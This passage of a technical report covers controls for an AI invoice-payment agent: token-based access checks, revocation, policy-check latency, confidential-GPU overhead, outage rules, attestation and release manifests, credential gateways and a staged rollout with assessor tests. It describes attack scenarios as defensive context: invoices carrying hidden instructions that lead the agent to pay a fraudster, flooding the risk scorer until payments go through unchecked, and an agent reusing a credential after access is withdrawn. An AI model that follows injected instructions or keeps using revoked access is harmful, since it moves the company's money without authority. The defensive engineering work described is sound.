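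Microsoft Entra ID evaluates Conditional Access whenever it issues or refreshes an access token, not on each call. A token gives access to a whole service and normally lasts 60 or 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026), although Microsoft's security guidance describes agents as acquiring tokens on every interaction. An agent could make dozens of payments before a token expires, and Entra ID would not receive the amount or payee of any of them.

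The risk level rates the likelihood that the agent is compromised as high, medium or low. It is the only condition Microsoft offers in policies aimed at agent identities. Its signals include access to unfamiliar services, a spike in sign-ins and repeated failed attempts. A payment caused by an injection may not trigger any of these, because the agent uses its usual service in its usual way.

If an agent uses its own identity, Entra ID can respond to high risk only by blocking the agent. It has no equivalent of the call to the accounts manager. Unless an administrator writes a policy to block them, Entra ID keeps issuing tokens to agents it has rated high risk.

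A company could also write the policy and find that it doesn't cover the invoice agent. That agent pays suppliers on behalf of the accounts manager, so Entra ID treats her as the subject of the token and applies the policies for users. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, records a clarification that policies aimed at agent identities don't apply in this case. Those policies also don't affect an agent that logs in with an API key.

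Conditional Access is therefore useful for blocking a hijacked agent, but it can't authorise or refuse a particular payment.

### Changing a decision in the middle of a task

A token issued at 10:00 can still be valid at 10:05, after the company has found an intruder in its email. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), an OpenID standard, lets systems alert each other straight away to events such as a revoked session or a higher risk level.

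Kasselman and colleagues want any system that receives such a message to act on it, for instance by ending the session, reducing the agent's rights or evaluating the policy again. The system must also stop using any saved decision that the message invalidates. For example, if a gateway saves the decision "this agent may pay this supplier" to save time, it must discard that decision at once.

Microsoft's version, Continuous Access Evaluation, has been generally available since January 2022. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that Entra ID and the services that accept its tokens send each other these events directly, so a service can refuse a token that hasn't expired.

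For programs, the feature is still in preview. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities (preview)*, it works only with Microsoft Graph, which gives access to data such as email and files. It covers the identities of a company's own business applications, and revokes access when an administrator disables or deletes one or when Microsoft detects high risk. Office 365 for IT Pros adds that an administrator can also manually mark an application as compromised, but that revocation works only if the application's token carries a particular marker.

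If the security team flags the invoice agent at 10:05, Microsoft's preview could stop it from reading more email through Graph, provided the agent runs under one of the covered identities. The preview would not affect a token from the bank's own authorisation server. The company's kill switch would stop the next payment at the gateway, and the bank could refuse the agent's tokens if it subscribed to the company's signals. None of these controls would reverse a payment made at 10:02.

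## Deploying and running these controls

These controls have to run every working day, for an agent that nearly always pays legitimate invoices. They add delay, break down, and reject legitimate software after an update. Many of the systems an agent uses can't support them at all.

### Delay on each call

Attestation and issuance happen once per credential. If an SVID lasts an hour and the SPIRE agent renews it in the background, even a ten-second attestation won't delay a payment once the invoice agent has started. The signature, the risk score and the policy decision add delay to every call.

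Suppose a month-end run takes 200 tool calls: 100 to read emails, 60 to open PDFs and 40 to make payments. If checking each call takes 15 milliseconds, the checks add 3 seconds. If four of the payments need approval and the accounts manager spends 3 minutes on each, approvals add 12 minutes, 240 times as long as the checks.

Fifteen milliseconds is a fair allowance. Open Policy Agent's documentation page *Policy Performance* gives a budget of about 1 millisecond for uses that need fast decisions. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a checker that runs on the agent's own computer and averaged 0.2 milliseconds, though over only nine test calls.

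The delay grows with the number of rules if the engine reads them one after another. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) tested such an engine with the matching rule placed last. The median delay rose from 0.06 milliseconds with 10 rules to 3 milliseconds with 1,000 and 17 milliseconds with 5,000. With 5,000 rules, the slowest 5% of requests took at least 108 milliseconds. Cedar avoids this by indexing its rules. In *ARACDE* (2026), which puts Cedar in front of databases, one evaluation took about 0.5 milliseconds with a single rule and 1.6 milliseconds with ten or more. The whole check added a steady 5 to 7 milliseconds per query, plus any network delay.

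How the company installs the engine can affect latency more than the rules do. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), the paper on Open Agent Passport, reports a 53-millisecond median that excludes the customer's network trip. The local version was slower, at 174 milliseconds, because it ran the check as a separate Python process. An engineer could probably remove most of that overhead by keeping the process running.

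Signatures add almost no delay. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports that signing a call takes about 0.1 milliseconds and verifying it slightly less, while having a language model review it takes 150 to 500 milliseconds. Having a model review all 200 calls would add 30 to 100 seconds.

Surapani and colleagues expect checks that also trace the delegation chain and the origin of each argument to take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. They suggest a fast path for familiar calls and a slow path for new or risky ones. An attacker could then send many borderline calls to use up the slow path's capacity. At the invoice company, a fraudster might send 300 emails in one morning announcing new bank details, which would overwhelm the accounts manager. Limiting pending requests per sender helps, unless the fraudster uses many addresses.

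The best remedy for slow approvals is to let the agent process other invoices while one awaits approval. The 12 minutes of waiting then delay four payments instead of the whole run.

### The cost of confidential GPUs

If the company runs its own model inside a TEE, every model call gets slower. Published overheads range from about 1% to 40%, mostly because the tests used different software and loads.

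*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured throughput losses of 4% to 8% on Nvidia's H100, and under 10% for models that run on a protected processor with no GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger losses. Compared with ordinary operation, throughput fell by 15% for a small model and 17% for a larger one. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by throughput in confidential mode.

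Their delay figures also need careful reading. The wait for the first token (a word or part of one) grew by 22% and 28%, but these waits lasted several minutes. The test sent the small model 10 requests a second, while the same GPU finished about one and a half a second in a separate test. The increase is therefore mostly a longer queue on an overloaded machine. The separate test kept a fixed number of requests in progress, and its median response times rose by 9% to 16%, except at one load where only the confidential machine had reached its limit. Wang and colleagues advise reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity, which seems a sensible starting point.

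*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports the widest range, with an overhead for running a model on Nvidia's newer B200 chips of 1% to 3% after tuning and 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, whose name suggests that it has an interest in a low figure, but their explanation is specific enough for others to check. Each time the processor sends the GPU a piece of work, the encrypted command channel adds about 12 microseconds. Their test program sent about 181 pieces for each step of text generation, and each step took 2.4 times as long as without protection. When the software recorded the whole step as one piece, the step took only 4% longer than without protection.

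This fixed overhead matters less when a GPU serves many requests together. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the H200, where overhead was high for short inputs and small batches and fell as both grew. A company with one invoice agent sends few requests at a time, so it should expect overhead near the high end of the range until it has measured its own.

If the model works for 3 seconds before each of the 200 calls, it runs for 10 minutes in total, and a 15% overhead adds 90 seconds. This is thirty times the delay from the policy checks but far less than the delay from the approvals. Asad and Grunseid didn't time attestation or the startup of a confidential virtual machine, so a company that starts a new one for every task has to measure those times too.

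### Thirty-five hours a year

A payment needs the identity system, the scorer, the policy decision point and the gateway. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four work 99.6% of the time (0.999⁴), so payments can't go through for about 35 hours a year.

This is tolerable for the invoice company. If outages come at random and the company works a 40-hour week, about 8 of those hours fall during working time, so roughly 40 of the year's 10,000 payments go out late.

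Running two copies of each service would in theory cut the total to about two minutes. The real figure will be higher, because both copies may share an expired certificate or receive the same faulty rules. Updating one copy a day before the other catches some of these mistakes.

The identity system deserves the most attention because every agent depends on it. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* warns that an outage of the token service can halt all of them. It recommends issuing credentials from several regions and allowing a limited grace period on cached ones. A longer grace period keeps agents working but gives a thief more time to use a stolen credential. If the SPIRE agent renews hourly SVIDs after 30 minutes, the invoice agent can keep working through a 30-minute outage with no grace period.

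The company should decide in advance what happens to each kind of call when something fails:

| What has failed | Payments | Reading invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scorer | Send every payment to a human | Continue |
| Policy decision point | Hold | Continue for a few minutes on a saved decision |
| Identity system or verifier | Continue until the credential expires, then hold | The same |
| Decision log | Hold | Continue, and keep entries on the gateway's disk |

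Letting payments through unscored during an outage would be a mistake because an attacker can cause one. A fraudster could flood the scorer with junk invoices until it fails, then send the fraudulent one. Holding a payment for an afternoon does little harm by comparison. Delay can do more harm when a hospital agent is ordering urgent medicines, so its owner might reasonably allow small orders from known suppliers during an outage.

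Cached authorisation decisions need a strict rule for when they can be reused. In *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, a cached decision stays valid only while the policy version and the relevant state are unchanged. Under this rule, caching suits a permission such as reading the invoices folder but not payments, because each payment changes the account's running total.

The gateway can also keep a signed copy of the rules and the public keys it uses to check credentials. It must not reuse an approval or rely on an out-of-date fraud list. If it can't reach the kill switch for more than about a minute, it should hold payments as if the switch had been activated.

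### Paying in an emergency

At some point, a supplier will need to be paid while the gateway is down. A setting that lets the agent pay without checks is a dangerous way to handle this. An attacker who found the setting would have no other control to defeat, and someone would forget to turn it off after a difficult week.

The company can pay more safely through the bank's ordinary website, where one employee enters the payment and another releases it, each with their own login and hardware key. The agent takes no part, so an instruction injected into it cannot trigger a payment this way.

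Engineers need emergency access, for example to replace faulty rules that block everything. They can keep a separate administrator account whose key takes two people to unlock. Each use should alert somebody outside the team, the session should end within an hour, and a manager should read the log the next day. If people use the account every month, it has become routine, and the company should fix whatever makes them need it.

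### Every update changes a reference value

The invoice agent might have 110 changes a year, or about two a week: 4 firmware updates, 12 rounds of operating-system patches, 26 releases of its image, 4 model changes, 52 prompt edits and 12 edits to tool definitions. If somebody forgets to update the reference values for one change in fifty, the company stops its own agent about twice a year.

*PRA-TLS* cites an experiment with Keylime, an open-source attestation system, in which unexpected operating-system updates caused uncompromised machines to fail attestation. The researchers who ran the experiment also found five ways for an attacker to evade the measurements.

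Repeated false failures may tempt engineers to measure less. Keylime lets them list paths for the verifier to skip, but an intruder can then leave a program in any of those paths without the verifier checking it.

*A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) offers a better way to handle operating-system patches. It uses a separate repository of modified packages that carry signatures for the files they install. The verifier can then accept a new file because of who signed it, without already having its hash on a list.

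For the agent itself, the company can publish a signed manifest with each release:

| Field | Release 58 |
|---|---|
| Image, prompt template, tool definitions, configuration | A separate hash for each |
| Model | Fixed version name, stated by the provider |
| Oldest firmware allowed | Version 12 |
| Valid from | Monday 09:00 |
| Release 57 ends | Wednesday 18:00 |
| Approved by | The head of finance systems and a security engineer |

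The order of work matters:

1. The build system calculates the hashes, and two people sign the manifest.
2. The verifier starts accepting release 58 alongside 57. An administrator adds the new image hash to SPIRE's registration entries, since SPIRE would otherwise refuse the new copies a name.
3. New copies of the agent start on 58, pass attestation and receive credentials.
4. Copies on 57 finish the invoices they have begun, then stop.
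5. On Wednesday evening, the verifier drops 57 and the administrator deletes its entry.

If the company skips step 2, every new copy fails. If it skips step 5, an intruder can still start release 57 and exploit a bug that release 58 fixed, even months later. A security fix therefore needs a shorter overlap than a change to the prompt's wording, perhaps an hour instead of two days.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for a service that two companies must both trust. Each company would approve the new manifest separately, and the new copy would get its key only after passing attestation. The paper treats this as future work and reports no tests. According to the paper, the hard part is keeping identities, keys and unfinished requests consistent during the change.

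Whoever signs manifests can make any program count as approved. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* recommends creating the list of accepted files in a secure environment, ideally on an encrypted computer with no internet connection. This process is realistic for quarterly firmware but not for weekly prompt edits. A reasonable compromise is a signing service in the build system that requires two human approvals and keeps its key in a hardware security module.

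### When a manufacturer withdraws a firmware version

A company can't control when a chip manufacturer declares a firmware version vulnerable. If the verifier requires the newest status, all servers on the old version can fail attestation on the same day, and their credentials then expire within the hour.

A company that rents its servers may be unable to install the fix, because the cloud provider controls the firmware. The company can then only move the agent to a patched server or wait.

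If a flaw lets a host forge evidence, the company should stop automatic payments immediately. For a lesser flaw, the verifier can report the machine as out of date for a fixed period, say 14 days, while the scorer raises the risk scores of large payments. In either case, the agent could meanwhile draft payments for a clerk to release, which keeps the business running.

A company can prepare for a firmware revocation by finding out how quickly its cloud provider installs firmware fixes and by rehearsing with one server's firmware marked as revoked.

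### Services that accept only an API key

Kanoon points out in *Everyone wants SPIFFE. Can You Afford to Build SPIRE Right?* that SPIFFE works only if both ends of a connection support it. Many online software services expect an API key or an OAuth token instead of an SVID. Old in-house programs often can't request an SVID, and Kanoon thinks they tend to hold the most sensitive credentials. He works for Aembit, which sells an alternative to running SPIRE.

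His account is a little too pessimistic about online services. He names Snowflake as one that SPIFFE can't reach, but Snowflake was among the companies whose documents on exchanging workload credentials circulated at the June WIMSE meeting. A buyer should look for such an exchange before settling for a key, though many smaller suppliers won't offer an exchange.

For those, the company can put the key in a gateway, which Infosys calls a credential broker. The agent connects to the gateway with its SVID, and the gateway checks each call, adds the API key and forwards the call. The agent never holds the key, so an attacker who takes over the agent can't copy it. The attacker can still send calls through the gateway, so the gateway has to check each one.

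The gateway is an attractive target. If it holds keys to 30 services, an intruder who takes it over can use each key from anywhere until somebody revokes it.

The company can reduce that loss by running a separate gateway for payments. It can also ask each service to accept the key only from the gateway's network address, and have the bank enforce its own daily limit.

Hardware evidence is probably more useful on the gateway than on the agent. The gateway runs code that rarely changes and doesn't follow instructions in emails, so a matching measurement is good evidence of how it will behave. The gateway also holds the keys an attacker most wants.

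### Laptops, several clouds and partners

No cloud provider can vouch for a server in the company's own building, so the company has to use a TPM or fall back on a join token. Laptops are even harder to verify. Many have a TPM, but their owners install software so often that no reference list could stay current. The simplest remedy is to run payment agents only on servers and let employees start tasks from their laptops.

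A company that uses several clouds gets different attestation evidence from each. SPIRE has plugins for the three largest providers, but an identity issued after a TPM check looks the same as one issued for a join token. An extra field in the credential could record how the machine was attested, so that the payments rule can require the stronger method.

Larger installations also run into outside services' limits on signing keys. With SPIFFE's JWT tokens, each additional SPIRE server adds keys that those services must accept. According to Kanoon, engineers at the job site Indeed found that Amazon's token service accepted about 100 keys, while Confluent, a data-streaming company, accepted only a handful. Neither company had documented its limit. The engineers persuaded Confluent to raise its limit, but Amazon's stayed the same.

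Working with partners that have their own trust roots is more a problem of agreement than of software. The invoice company and its bank can exchange public keys and write down which names each will accept. This is manageable with one bank, but not with hundreds of suppliers that have their own agents.

Surapani and colleagues found no documented system in which one company's agent hands work to another's, and rated a hypothetical one instead. It met none of their seven requirements, even partly. Each company checks only its own half of the chain, cancelling a task in one company doesn't stop the other's agent, and no shared log connects the two.

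Card companies have made more progress. Infosys describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, in which a merchant checks an agent's signature against a directory that Visa runs, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records the buyer's consent in three signed documents. Both are designed for purchases from merchants, so they may not help with a bank transfer to a supplier.

### Staff and money

SPIRE is free software, but Kanoon estimates that running it takes one to three engineers for as long as it is in use. He counts 8 to 10 components in a working installation, including a database, protected signing keys, proxies, a policy engine and monitoring.

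For the time to build it, he cites Defakto, which sells a commercial SPIFFE product and estimates 6 to 12 months for small installations and 12 to 24 for complex ones. Both companies profit if readers find SPIRE difficult, so these estimates may be high. They don't look absurd, though, given that a single undocumented limit held up Indeed's engineers.

Two engineers for 18 months, at £100,000 a year each, would cost £300,000. At the fraud rate assumed earlier and £20,000 per bad call, the invoice agent's expected loss is about £2,000 a year. That figure excludes losses from an intruder who takes over the server and empties the account, which is the risk that attestation addresses. Even so, few companies could justify deploying SPIRE for a single agent, though it makes sense when hundreds of workloads share it.

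A smaller company can use the workload identities its cloud provider already issues, or buy a packaged version of SPIRE. Red Hat sells one for OpenShift, its version of Kubernetes, that handles installation and maintenance.

Surapani and colleagues observe that whoever runs a tool must build the checks, while most of the benefit goes to the company whose agent is calling the tool. They compare this with web certificates and email authentication, which spread slowly for the same reason. The bank has to pay to verify signed requests that mainly protect its customer, so it may wait until customers or regulators insist.

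### Survey figures

Most adoption figures come from companies that sell identity products or from their partners. Kanoon cites a 2025 survey of 285 security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which 23% of organisations had a formal company-wide strategy for agent identity. He also cites a survey by the Alliance and Strata Identity, an identity vendor, in which 18% were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents.

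These numbers suggest that few companies feel ready, which is believable. But they measure whether companies have a strategy and feel confident, not whether they have attested anything.

Counts of machine identities are even less reliable. Kanoon says these identities outnumber people 45 to 1, while Infosys cites an industry survey that found more than 80 to 1. The figures could easily differ this much depending on whether every short-lived container counts as an identity.

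Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter by a practitioner who spent years on US government systems, judges that most organisations are still between the first two of the four stages in the government's zero-trust maturity model. He blames old systems, tight budgets, staff shortages and internal politics. If he is right, many companies would be adding controls for agents before finishing those for people.

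### An order of introduction

According to a summary by Varonis, Anthropic's guide sets out eight phases covering identity, access, sandboxing, input and output checks, and memory. A company that wants the controls described here needs only five steps if a human already approves risky transfers. It should start with the low-cost steps that show where its agents are, and leave hardware until last.

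| Step | What the company does | What an assessor should test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | Lists every agent with its owner, tools, credentials and largest possible loss | Trace a month of payments and model-provider bills back to agents on the list |
| 2. Short-lived credentials | Replaces static keys, and moves the rest into a gateway | Use a copied credential from another machine; delete a registration entry and time how long the agent keeps working |
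| 3. Decisions logged but not enforced | Runs the rules and the score on live calls without blocking any | Compare the log with the bank statement; send calls that the rules should refuse and read the logged answers |
| 4. Enforcement on the most harmful calls | Blocks or holds payments | Send an invoice with hidden instructions; change the payee after approval; switch off the scorer; try to reach the bank without the gateway |
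| 5. Hardware evidence | Requires attestation for the gateway, then for the agent | Alter a measured file and restart; start an expired release; answer the verifier's challenge from another machine |

Surapani and colleagues want each of an assessor's questions answered with a policy, a log excerpt or a test result rather than an assurance. The assessor should run these tests on a copy of the system, with a test account at the bank.

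The bills matter in step 1 because providers still charge for agents that people have forgotten. A charge that matches nothing on the list usually means somebody has built an agent without telling anyone.

Step 2 should include cancelling a task while it runs. Surapani and colleagues outline a test in which a user gives an agent an hour's access to a database and withdraws it after 45 minutes. A query at minute 50 must fail, and the assessor should also check what happens to a query already running at minute 45. In their attack version of the test, the agent saves its credential and tries it again after access is withdrawn.

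Step 3 should last through at least one month-end, because ordinary weeks won't show which rules would block legitimate payments during busy ones. Besides the fields shown earlier, each log entry should include an identifier that links the model's output to the call that followed, as Red Hat recommends. A payment that appears on the bank statement but not in the log has bypassed the gateway, and the company should close that route before it starts enforcing the rules.

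In step 4, the assessor should send legitimate payments as well as attacks, because a gateway that refuses everything would pass every attack test. Red Hat also recommends a second check inside the tool, in case the gateway fails, so the assessor should send a payment above the limit directly to the bank's test system. RAND's *Access Controls* relays OWASP's advice to write automated tests for authorisation rules, and the company can run these whenever a rule changes.

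In their checklist, Surapani and colleagues also ask whether any decision relies on the model's stated purpose being true, and whether two permitted tools could together disclose more than the task requires. They say most deployments can't yet answer either question well.

Many companies can stop after step 4. For those that continue, *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) provides a simple test for step 5. In its experiment, Keylime took less than a second to detect that a script outside the approved list had run. An assessor can run an unapproved script on a test server and then time how long the agent's credential continues to work. If the verifier detects the script within a second but the bank accepts the credential for another 40 minutes, the company still needs to improve revocation.
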